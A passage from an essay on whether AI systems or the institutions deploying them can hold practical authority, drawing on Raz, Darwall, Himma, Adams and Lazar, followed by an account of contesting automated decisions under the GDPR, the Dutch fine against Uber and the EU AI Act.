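It also raises a doubt about where the duty comes from. If the same satnav is in an ambulance carrying a dying patient, the driver has a duty to take the fastest route, and she wrongs the patient if she ignores the satnav for no good reason. But she already had a duty to hurry, and the satnav only showed her what it required. The wildfire app does slightly more, because thousands of people follow it and their movements change which road is safe for everyone else. Even so, people can change each other's duties without commanding anything. Adams's *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* points out that a pedestrian gives drivers a duty to stop by stepping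 onto a crossing, whereas a traffic officer does so by telling them to. The app changes the resident's duties in the same way that the pedestrian changes the drivers' duties.

### Superior judgement and the right to command

Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. If someone would do better by treating a source as an authority, they have a reason to treat it as one, but Darwall thinks this reason cannot make the source an authority. For Darwall, authority includes the standing to demand compliance and to hold people to account when they do not comply. No amount of expertise creates this standing. Adams observes that smokers commonly respond "Just who do you think you are?" when a stranger tells them to stop, even though the stranger is probably right about their health.

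Raz answered that Darwall had conflated the power to impose duties with a right to rule, which would mean that people owed their obedience to the authority. Raz's theory concerns only the power. This reply suits an AI system rather well, because one could say that the resident has a duty to follow the app without owing it anything or giving it a grievance if she doesn't. A case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams shows the reply's weakness. George opposes the Nazis but accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory, knowing that he will run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. He serves his own reasons best by doing as they direct. By the normal justification thesis, they therefore have authority over him, which is very hard to believe.

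Some defenders of Raz add conditions to exclude the Nazis. But once the theory needs those conditions, being a better guide to someone's reasons is not enough to establish authority, and the argument for the app can no longer rely on its first premise. Scott Hershovitz's *The Role of Authority* similarly argues that being able to play authority's role is not enough to have authority.

Himma (2026), in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, goes further and treats expertise as irrelevant. A lawyer could have infallible views about the law and still bind nobody, while a judge who understands it less well binds the parties because the legal system gives her the right to. Himma is writing about de facto authority, which exists as a social fact whether or not it is morally justified, so this doesn't refute Raz, whose tests are for legitimate authority. But it does describe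 how people usually respond to an order, which is to look for the rules that entitle someone to give it.

More surprisingly, Himma claims that a directive has authority only if it is backed by a penalty likely to deter enough disobedience for the authority to achieve at least its minimum aims. The penalty can be mild, such as a failing grade. Himma argues that an authority needs a special right to impose the penalty, because doing so would otherwise be forbidden. Saying "you must do this" requires no such right, since anyone may say it, just as anyone may say that the sky is blue. By this test, a chatbot's instruction to leave a job is only a suggestion, however persuasive it is.

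The smoker example is a problem for this argument, because the stranger threatens nothing yet does seem to need a right he doesn't have. Himma allows for rules of etiquette, but the complaint against the stranger may not be only that he is rude. Adams thinks that commanding someone ranks them below the commander on a question about their own reasons, and that this needs justifying even if disobeying has no bad consequences for them. If that is correct, a penalty is not what distinguishes a command from advice, although penalties may well be what make most institutions' commands effective.

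### What people can know about the system

Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they usually can. Showing that people would do better by following an authority gives them grounds to go along with it as a working assumption, but not to believe that it is legitimate. They may also be unable to tell whether following it helps them do what reason requires, because what reason requires is often vague.

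Placani is not writing about AI, and opacity worsens these problems less than one might expect, because the resident can know that the app gets people out without knowing how it picks a road. Opacity is a greater problem for the dependence thesis. She cannot tell from evacuation times what the app would do if the safest road for her were the worst for everybody else, or whether a sponsor has influenced the routes. Someone has to inspect the system to find that out. And there is no record to check when people disagree about what a good outcome would be, as they do about when a father should move into care.

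Some people do not know that a system has assessed them. Himma compares being under an authority to being married, since a person cannot be in either position without being able to find out. A score that a lender or an employer calculates in secret therefore cannot have authority over a person, although it can do her considerable harm.

### A habit instead of a duty

In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley accepts most of Raz's framework and uses it to argue against preemption. Raz justifies deference by its results. Quigley argues that an automatic habit of obeying the law, which a person can break when something is plainly wrong, would have better results than treating the law as excluding one's other reasons. Such a habit saves time and can reduce the influence of bias. If the habit does better, then by Raz's own standard the exclusionary reasons do not exist.

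Quigley writes about the state, but the point also applies to the app. Suppose five of every hundred instructions it gives are bad, and three of those five are obviously bad because flames are visible across the road. A resident who never looked up from her phone would go the right way 95 times. One who followed the app by habit but watched the road would go the right way 98 times, provided she never imagined danger where there was none. Raz's view gives the same result, since he allows for clear mistakes. Raz and Quigley would therefore have residents act in nearly the same way, but they would describe a resident who takes the southern road on a hunch differently, Raz as breaching a duty and Quigley as breaking a good habit.

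Quigley's description seems to fit AI systems better. It explains why following a reliable system is sensible without requiring anyone to believe that software has removed some of their reasons. It does assume that people can follow a habit and still break it when they should. Doctors have overridden diagnostic systems that were more accurate than they were, which suggests that many people make exceptions at the wrong times. That is a reason to train the habit or limit the exceptions to a short list, but it doesn't show that the system can oblige people to follow it.

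### Authority as a relationship

Adams thinks that Raz considers only when it makes sense for a person to defer to an authority, and that we must also ask when someone is entitled to demand deference. Adams sets four conditions: duty, precedence, acceptance and trustworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance requires the authority to recognise the responsibility that comes with being able to change other people's duties, and trustworthiness requires it to be sufficiently trustworthy.

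Trustworthiness here means more than reliability. In an example Adams uses, Kant's neighbours may have timed their day by his regular walk, so their plans would have been upset if he stayed indoors. But he didn't know they were relying on him and had taken on no responsibility for their schedules. A subject's position is different because the person commanding her knows that she is exposed to the consequences and has asked her to be. If the wildfire app doesn't understand what people stand to lose, they rely on it much as the neighbours relied on Kant. The volunteers do understand this, and they invited people to depend on the app.

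In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) consider a simpler version of the requirement, that only something capable of moral responsibility can have authority. An AI system that issued orders would then be like a small girl who bosses her older siblings about. They may play along, but they are not obliged to obey her. Earp and colleagues leave open whether this is right. They also predict that people may grant AI systems an informal authority anyway, and imagine an AI teacher so skilled that pupils, parents and administrators come to feel that the class ought to do what it says.

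That feeling would not settle whether the pupils have a moral duty. It matters more on Himma's account, because de facto authority depends partly on whether people treat a claim of right as plausible. If the school's rules gave the AI teacher the right to set homework and fail pupils who did not hand it in, and the pupils went along with this, Himma's main conditions would nearly be met. This leaves open whether software can claim a right at all. The simpler reading is that the school has claimed the right and exercises its authority through the software.

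A Razian may object that this focus on the commander is misplaced, because a woman fleeing a fire does not care whether the app can feel remorse. That is true while she is driving. But if the northern road turns out to be blocked and someone dies there, people will want to know who told them to take it and why, and they will ask the volunteers.

### Authority and coercion

Much of what AI systems do to people involves no command. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed. The car makes its passenger slow down whether or not she recognises any duty to do so. This is coercive power, which works by restricting what people can do, rather than authority, which works by giving them reasons.

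Power and authority can each exist without the other. Star and Delmas report Raz's observation that someone who knocked out people who had a dangerous disease and locked them up to protect the public might be justified, but would not be exercising authority over them. The cut to Tammy Dobbs's care hours in Arkansas was similar, since it gave her no duty to use less care.

Steingrüber and Baum add two qualifications that narrow the charge of coercion. First, a restriction is coercive only if the person cannot easily go elsewhere. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce a customer who can walk to a butcher, but it might if the assistant were the only practical way to shop. Second, when there is coercion, the coercer is whoever set the constraints and the AI system is the means, just as a man who controls his wife's bank account uses the account to coerce her.

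The distinction between authority and restriction affects how a person may respond. Evading an instruction that has real authority is a breach of duty, but getting round a restriction is not wrong unless the person has some other duty not to. Authority and restriction also need different justifications. A deployer that blocks people's choices can't justify this merely by showing that they would have chosen worse. Even on Raz's theory, that would support at most a duty to follow directives, and the deployer has issued none.

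### When a deployer adopts the system

Suppose the county now adopts the wildfire app, passes an ordinance that requires residents to follow its routes in an emergency, and fines those who don't. The software is unchanged, so its routes are no more accurate than before. For Himma, authority first appears here, and it belongs to the county, which has the legal right to give orders and the means to enforce them. Darwall's theory also points to the county, or to the community it represents, because residents can be accountable to people but not to an app. To apply Adams's conditions, we would ask about the officials, for example whether they test the routes and accept responsibility for the bad ones. If authority requires moral responsibility, a possibility that Earp and colleagues leave open, then the county could have authority but the app could not, unless AI systems can be morally responsible.

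Only Raz's theory and the thinner notion that Star and Delmas prefer leave much room for the app to have had authority before the county acted. Even Raz's theory leaves that room only if directives can exist without intentions and the two tests are sufficient in this case, and George's factory gives a strong reason to doubt that the tests are sufficient. Quigley's resident would follow the app out of habit both before and after the ordinance, watching the road each time. A highly reliable system can therefore give people excellent reasons to follow its instructions, and can show them what they owe to one another, but it probably cannot create an obligation simply by issuing an instruction.

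An organization that uses an AI system to make a decision must show that it has the right to make that decision. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) holds that those who exercise power in an institution should be the people with the authority to do so there. A county cannot establish that authority by showing that its software performs well.

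## When an institution's AI decisions must be complied with

An institution with the right to make a decision will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose a court orders a man to repay a loan that he has already repaid. The judge heard both sides and weighed the evidence honestly, but a receipt had gone missing. The man may appeal, but unless he wins he has to pay, and a bailiff may collect the money. A neighbour who took the money after reaching the same conclusion from the same evidence would be stealing, and the man would be entitled to stop him.

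### The right to err

The court and the neighbour make the same mistake, but only the court has legitimacy, the moral right of an institution to make a decision and have it stand. That right includes a limited right to err. The court has no right to be careless, and its judgment doesn't make it true that the man owed the money. But the court's mistake doesn't entitle him to hide his savings from the bailiff.

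One reason to give institutions such a right is that people disagree. Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, points out that institutions could not function if everyone interfered with them according to their own idea of what is good. The losing side in a lawsuit, for example, usually thinks the court has made a mistake. Fairness may be another reason. *Legitimate Injustice and Acting for Others* compares a legitimate government to a trustee who holds power for the people, which would explain why they may have to put up with officials' mistakes, even unjust ones. If a court works for everyone, everyone can fairly bear some of the harm from its errors. The essay adds that the conditions for this protection are demanding and many existing institutions do not meet them.

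On either explanation, the right to err depends on how the decision was made and who made it. A bribed judge is not acting for the people in front of her, and a judge without jurisdiction has no more right to the man's money than the neighbour.

Suppose a benefits agency replaces caseworkers who get 5% of cases wrong with a system that gets 2% wrong. Out of 1,000 claimants, 20 now suffer a mistake instead of 50. That is a good reason to make the change, but it doesn't explain why those 20 should accept the mistakes in their cases. They might have accepted a caseworker's mistake because a law gave caseworkers the power to decide and set rules for using it. Whether they should also accept the system's mistakes depends on whether that law covers the people who built the system and whether anyone can tell which rules the system applies.

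### Lazar's publicity argument

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that an institution can lose its right to decide by using systems that nobody can explain. He divides legitimacy in the broad sense into two parts. Procedural legitimacy means that an institution uses its power within proper rules, and proper authority means that it has the right to use that power at all. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues roughly as follows:

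1. Institutions use computational systems to gain new power over people or to intensify power they already have.
2. Unless something of overwhelming importance is at stake, they may exercise this power only with procedural legitimacy and proper authority, however good their aims.
3. They have neither unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they have them.
4. People can find this out only if the institution can explain how it makes its decisions.
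5. Secrecy, complexity and inscrutable models get in the way of such explanations.
6. So an institution that cannot explain its system generally may not use it to exercise power.

Lazar uses "power" to mean the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. His example of new power is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess the risk that defendants will reoffend. The head of the company behind COMPAS can influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions by telling engineers which definition of fairness to use, whereas people could once do this only through legislatures and courts.

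The third step is the boldest because it makes the ability to check how power is used part of legitimacy itself, not just a useful safeguard. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power well but whose citizens could never find out whether it was following its own rules. They could not hold it to those rules, and Lazar thinks they would also lack equal standing with their rulers, because people who cannot tell whether others treat them as equals do not have equal relations with them.

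Lazar makes the same point about authority with the example of a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables at random. It notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish she didn't drop, and he has no way of showing that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. One could also say that he has authority but can't prove it, much as a passenger who has lost her ticket has still paid her fare. The distinction makes little difference to the passer-by, since nobody could reasonably blame her for walking on.

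Lazar demands a more modest explanation than readers of the argument might expect. Institutions owe it to the people their decisions are about, but primarily to the whole political community, whose authorisation they need. It must make sense to a reasonably competent citizen. It can often describe the system as a whole instead of each decision, and the institution need only be able to produce it on request. Where secrecy matters, as it does for an army, elected representatives can receive it in private. The explanation should show which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made which choices on whose authority.

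Citizens can follow an explanation like this, and see a mistake in the rule, without knowing much about computing. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the scheme averaged each person's income over the year, which Lazar says it should not have done. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was out of work and claiming benefits.

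Some people reply that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since most patients would prefer a mysterious treatment that works to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar objects that the same reasoning would also excuse a wise dictator. He adds that medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in clinical trials, and doctors and patients mostly want the same thing. By contrast, a court that detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned to court. Lazar also denies that he holds machines to a higher standard than people, whose motives are often obscure too, because a human official can explain what procedure she followed and what evidence she used without analysing her own mind.

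### Acceptance, accuracy and entitlement

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) complains that research on automated decisions rarely asks why those in charge have the right to make them. Much of it asks instead whether the public accepts a system. Public acceptance matters because an agency that everyone distrusts will struggle, but the public can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such errors are especially likely with automated systems, which people get used to, take to be objective and often cannot inspect. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, mixes the right to decide with public acceptance. It asks whether it is fair to deploy a system at all, then says institutions need legitimacy because people have to believe that those institutions are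 broadly in line with social values.

Other researchers look for legitimacy in fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Stone and Mittelstadt reply with the example of an excellent investor whose friend invests recklessly. The investor would manage the friend's savings better than she does, fairly and with her interests at heart, but still has no right to take them over. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives an institutional version, in which a system classifies benefit claims correctly but the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule.

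This doesn't make every automated decision suspect. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an insurer with the legal power to set premiums may already have the permission it needs to set them with software. They are concerned with new power, which arises when outside experts in effect make policy or when software changes what an institution can do.

### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

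Stone and Mittelstadt consider three accounts from political philosophy of what could give someone the right to that new power. They think two of these, consent and public reason, mostly fail.

Consent has to be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is assessing them, and many could not understand it if they did. Refusing is also difficult. A defendant has only one court to go to, and a parent may live too far from any school without algorithmic admissions. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so a rule of consent would leave them most exposed to power they have not really agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can work, at best, only where little is at stake.

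Public reason is John Rawls's idea that those in power should justify the essentials of a constitution by considerations that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. It suits very general questions, such as whether citizens should have equal political rights. People who design a risk score for courts have to settle much more detailed questions. How many people who would never have reoffended may a court detain to prevent one crime? Reasonable people disagree about this, and shared principles do not settle it. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups with a lot in common, such as members of a profession.

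Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. But millions of decision subjects can't vote on every design choice, most lack the expertise, and wealth gives some citizens far more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that voters can act through representatives they control, and that legislatures can set limits and leave technical choices to experts, as they already do with insurance. They concede the inequality but argue that imperfect democracy still confers some legitimacy.

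Lazar also thinks that legitimacy comes in degrees. Brinkmann (2024), in *Degrees of Legitimacy*, examines several ways of making sense of this and finds none convincing. The problem is also practical, because a claimant billed by a partly legitimate agency can hardly settle the bill by paying part of it. Perhaps she instead has a weaker reason to pay, which other reasons can more easily outweigh.

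### Government by lottery and by machine

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) considers whether good results might make up for a lack of authorisation, which is so hard to get. It starts from Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with legislatures chosen by lot. Each would have about 300 members, handle a single issue and replace a third of its members every year. Guerrero expects them to be harder to corrupt than politicians and to produce better laws that are closer to what people want. Slater grants all this for the sake of argument, but points out that if only these benefits matter, an AI system might do better still. He imagines one called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, which follows public opinion continuously and writes excellent laws. The citizens eventually vote in a referendum to let it legislate on its own.

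Slater thinks that under both systems, society does not authorise its important decisions, as it must if it is to govern itself. Similarly, an assistant who orders new furniture without asking wrongs his employer, even if she would have ordered the same furniture. Slater has the same objection to three hundred farmers and nurses chosen by lottery as to Landru, so the trouble with Landru is not only that it is a machine.

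He thinks authorisation must be regular and informed. The lottery's legislators could meet both conditions by explaining their proposals and putting them to a vote. Landru could meet them only if it gave reasons that at least some people could understand and pass on to others, so a black box could not meet them.

This is a good argument that well-governed people can still lack self-government. It's less clear that they could disobey Landru's laws. They did vote for it, and Slater concedes that an assistant whose employer has told him to make such decisions does not wrong her by making them. Juries are also chosen by lot, and their verdicts bind because the law gives juries the power to reach them. Good results don't replace authorisation, then, but authorisation need not come one decision at a time. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) is stricter about decisions that involve fundamental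 rights, coercion or irreversible harm, and holds that the chain of authorisation must end in a human decision-maker. (Whether people can demand a human decision in their own case is a further question.)

### Following guidance that nobody can explain

In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira defends relying on systems that people cannot understand. The worry is that someone who follows such a system gives up her agency, because she can't judge when it is misleading her. Ferreira replies that societies have always divided the work of deliberation. Patients follow medical advice that they could not assess without years of training. Courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because they doubt their own expertise.

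Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity, in which a person understands what justifies the guidance, from mere conformity, in which she only follows it. A child who keeps away from the stove avoids getting burnt whether she understands burns or is only obeying her parents. A bank manager can sort loan applications with a model that nobody can explain, and if it sorts them well, the money still goes to businesses that can repay it. If people insisted on understanding everything they followed, they could achieve only what they could work out for themselves.

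Ferreira assumes that the process works and does not consider deliberate secrecy. He also admits that people who merely conform are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations. For example, a manager who notices that the model considers customer reviews may give them far too much weight in the next case. A further limit is that the child and the manager want what the process is meant to achieve, whereas an applicant whom the model turns down wants the loan. She can accept not understanding the model and still ask what gives the bank the right to use it on her.

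Ferreira and Lazar therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Ferreira explains how a user can sensibly follow an opaque system, while Lazar asks what entitles an institution to impose one. They would still disagree about a model with an excellent record whose reasons nobody can recover. Ferreira would judge it by its results, whereas Lazar would want evidence that its outputs depend on the factors that ought to matter. Lazar's demand seems better when an institution uses the model on people who have not chosen it.

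### What people could reasonably endorse

A vote can authorise a system and still leave a minority with a serious complaint. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, whose book on algorithms and autonomy includes *Democratic obligations and technological threats to legitimacy*, offer a test that gives weight to that complaint. Subjecting people to an algorithmic system is permissible only if principles that each of them could reasonably endorse would allow it. Whether a system passes depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether some of them bear an unfair share of the burden.

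They apply the test to IMPACT, which Washington, DC used to find and dismiss ineffective teachers. Much of a teacher's score came from her pupils' annual test results, which are a noisy measure of teaching and are also affected by poverty. Teachers could reasonably accept dismissal for bad teaching, but not on this evidence. A teacher might have endorsed the same flawed system if the schools had sent her the score privately, as feedback, because so little would have depended on it.

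The test can rule out a system, but passing it doesn't give anyone the right to run the system. Even if your reckless friend could reasonably endorse your plan for her savings, you would still need her permission.

### What a person owes an agency and a platform

A duty not to interfere with an institution is weaker than a duty to comply with it. It requires people only to let the institution carry out its decision, and so not to forge documents, break into its computers or threaten its staff. Adams thinks that legitimacy in itself is only a right to function without coercive interference, whether the institution is a social club or a state. On this view, any further duty has to follow from what a particular institution needs to function. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, similarly takes authority to imply a duty not to resist and, usually, some reason to comply.

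A benefits agency could hardly function if people returned overpayments only when they agreed that they owed them, so people do seem to have a duty to comply when the agency is legitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties an agency's legitimacy to the principles of administrative law: legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review. If the agency respects these principles, a claimant who gets a mistaken bill has to pay it or appeal. Robodebt did not respect them, so its letters gave people no duty to pay, though anyone who had been overpaid would still have owed the money.

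If Arkansas's cut to Tammy Dobbs's care hours had been legitimate, she would have had a duty not to get around it, for instance by exaggerating her needs to the assessor. Lying is wrong for other reasons too, but many people would blame her less for deceiving a scoring system that nobody could explain than for deceiving a nurse who had listened to her. The right to err helps explain this, because the department had a weaker claim that she should accept its mistakes.

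Public bodies act in the community's name. Lazar distinguishes power that private companies exercise on the community's behalf from power they exercise merely with its permission. A video platform that bans cookery videos because it prefers sport is acting with the community's permission. A user whose recipe is removed owes it to the platform not to interfere. She may also owe it compliance with its rules if she agreed to them and had a reasonable alternative. Either way, she can post the recipe elsewhere and publicly criticize the rule.

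When a platform polices copyright, it does a job the state has handed it, so Lazar would hold it to much the same standards as a public body. He argues that platforms fail these standards because, to avoid liability, they remove too much, and so rewrite copyright law without authority. If a platform removes a user's lawful clip, she may have to accept that it is gone from that site, but she has no duty to accept that she broke the law. She might have that duty if a court had ruled against her.

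Good procedures alone do not solve this problem. Lazar thinks that the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its content decisions, often decides reasonably and by impeccable procedures, but still lacks the authority to govern because Facebook alone chose to give it that role. The problem also remains when users can't disobey. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there needs a duty to obey, but residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose what to forbid.

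Some companies have no claim even to non-interference. Clearview AI built a facial recognition model on images that, according to Lazar, it scraped illicitly. A woman who covers her face in the street to stay out of such a database seems to owe the company nothing. If a police officer with a lawful reason asks her to uncover it, she may have a duty to the officer to do so.

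## The right to contest an AI decision, and whether there is a duty to

Telling a claimant to either pay a mistaken bill or appeal it is reasonable only if her appeal could succeed. Contestation means challenging a decision through a process that can change it, and many complaint forms and helplines don't provide such a process.

### What an appeal needs in order to work

Suppose Samira drives for a ride-hailing company. Its software detects that four of her trips last week were much longer than the shortest route, and it suspends her account for suspected fraud. She took longer routes because the police had closed a bridge. She can fully answer the accusation, but whether that helps her depends on the company.

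To contest a decision, a ride-hailing driver has to know that it was made and that she can challenge it. If the app stops offering her passengers, she may think business is slow. Even people who know about a decision often don't know their rights. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them.

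The company has to give her specific reasons. "Irregular activity" is too vague for her to dispute, but if the company lists the four trips, she can point to the bridge to explain them. A general account of how the software detects fraud would not tell her which trips to explain. She would need that account, though, to object to the rule itself, for instance because it treats every long detour as dishonest.

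Her answer then has to reach a reviewer who can see the map and lift the suspension. A reviewer who sees only the words "high risk" can't find out about the bridge. In draft guidance from 2025, which PPC Land summarises, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when they should. Reviewers who have only one minute for each case may rarely use that power, even if they formally have it.

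Both of them need the record, which may be missing for ordinary reasons. Arkansas had lost the data behind its care hours, and a company might delete location data after a month. Companies can also make the record hard to get. According to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to access their personal data.

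Time limits should give Samira long enough to collect her evidence and make the company answer before she runs out of money. If the review takes eight weeks, she loses eight weeks' income even if she wins. One solution is to suspend the decision until the review is over, as Arkansas did for care recipients who appealed within ten days. This works better for cuts in care than for suspected fraud, because a driver who was cheating passengers could carry on for those eight weeks.

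Finally, winning has to make a difference. The company might reopen Samira's account without paying her lost earnings, or leave the fraud warning on her file, so that she is suspended again the next time a bridge closes. And if it corrects only her case, the other drivers who used the same diversion stay suspended.

### The fine against Uber

Real drivers have been in much the same position. On August 17, 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber 824.99 million euros for using software to deactivate drivers' accounts. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only Ireland's 2023 fine of 1.2 billion euros against Meta was larger.

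The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It investigated incidents between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, which the GDPR generally prohibits, and had not told them enough about this.

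Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged for fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these counted as automated decisions because no human took part, and that they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn. Uber could score its drivers and remove them with good reason, but no legal exception allowed it to cut off their income without human involvement.

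Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final judicial decision. The company called the fine disproportionate. It told Vimal (2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*) that the authority had examined policies Uber dropped years ago, and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. Uber also disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently closed those accounts without human review, and that it never automated any permanent deactivations. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automated them for drivers with low ratings.

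Uber added that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. This is a fair point about the size of the fine, although the figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions. It is a weak defence of the practice, because human review of 126 cases a year, about one every three days, would have cost Uber almost nothing.

The drivers' complaint led to a change in practice and a fine of about 1.85% of Uber's annual turnover, but the fine does not compensate the drivers. A driver whose account Uber blocked in 2019 has waited seven years. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to get them compensation.

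Individual lawsuits can be quicker. *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021) reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to take back five British drivers and one Dutch driver. They said that mistaken information from Uber's technology had led to false accusations of fraud, and that the company had not given them proper evidence. But this was a default judgment, made without hearing a defence from Uber, so we can learn little from it about how strong the company's evidence was.

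### Article 22 of the GDPR

According to the Dutch authority, Uber broke Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that it is a prohibition in principle, so a company can be in breach even if the person affected never objects.

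A bank turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, two companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one produce the score and the other act on it.

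*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR doesn't specify them. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

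The GDPR's right to contest covers fairly few decisions. If an official with real authority looks at an output and agrees with it, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, even if she agrees with 99 outputs in every 100. Other law may provide an appeal, as it usually does for public benefits, but a rejected job applicant may have none. Courts can still treat a decision as automated if the human check was only nominal. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal did so for several of Uber's dismissals because staff involvement was little more than symbolic.

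The GDPR also helps people get reasons for a decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Samira would benefit more from learning that her suspension depended on four long trips than from seeing the code.

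### Britain and the rules for platform work

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that a British organisation can now base these decisions on its "legitimate interests" and no longer needs a contract, a law or consent. A legitimate interest is roughly a genuine need that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh. The organisation must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the result, including by getting a human to review it. The rules for sensitive data remain tighter.

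The law firm warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK. But the EU bans significant automated decisions, with some exceptions, whereas the UK generally permits them and relies on people to challenge the bad ones. A weak appeals process therefore does more damage in the UK, where fewer safeguards apply before a decision takes effect.

The EU has instead given drivers and couriers stronger protection. Its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. These rules would give Samira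 nearly everything she needs, as long as the reviewer checked the map.

### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act has any effect yet

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* was meant to cover decisions that people make with the help of AI, which Article 22 barely addresses. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. Someone significantly affected by the decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision if she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the right applies even with a human in the loop. It is only a right to an explanation, so anyone who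 wants the decision changed has to challenge it under another law.

According to the guide, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. But a week and a half before then, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Whether it also postponed Article 86 depends on the combined effect of three provisions.

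On paper, the date for Article 86 did not change. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the AI Act became generally applicable on August 2. The amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

But the rule that makes the systems on the list "high-risk" is in one of the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody yet has a right that depends on that status. A claimant could answer that the list already exists and that Article 86 refers to it.

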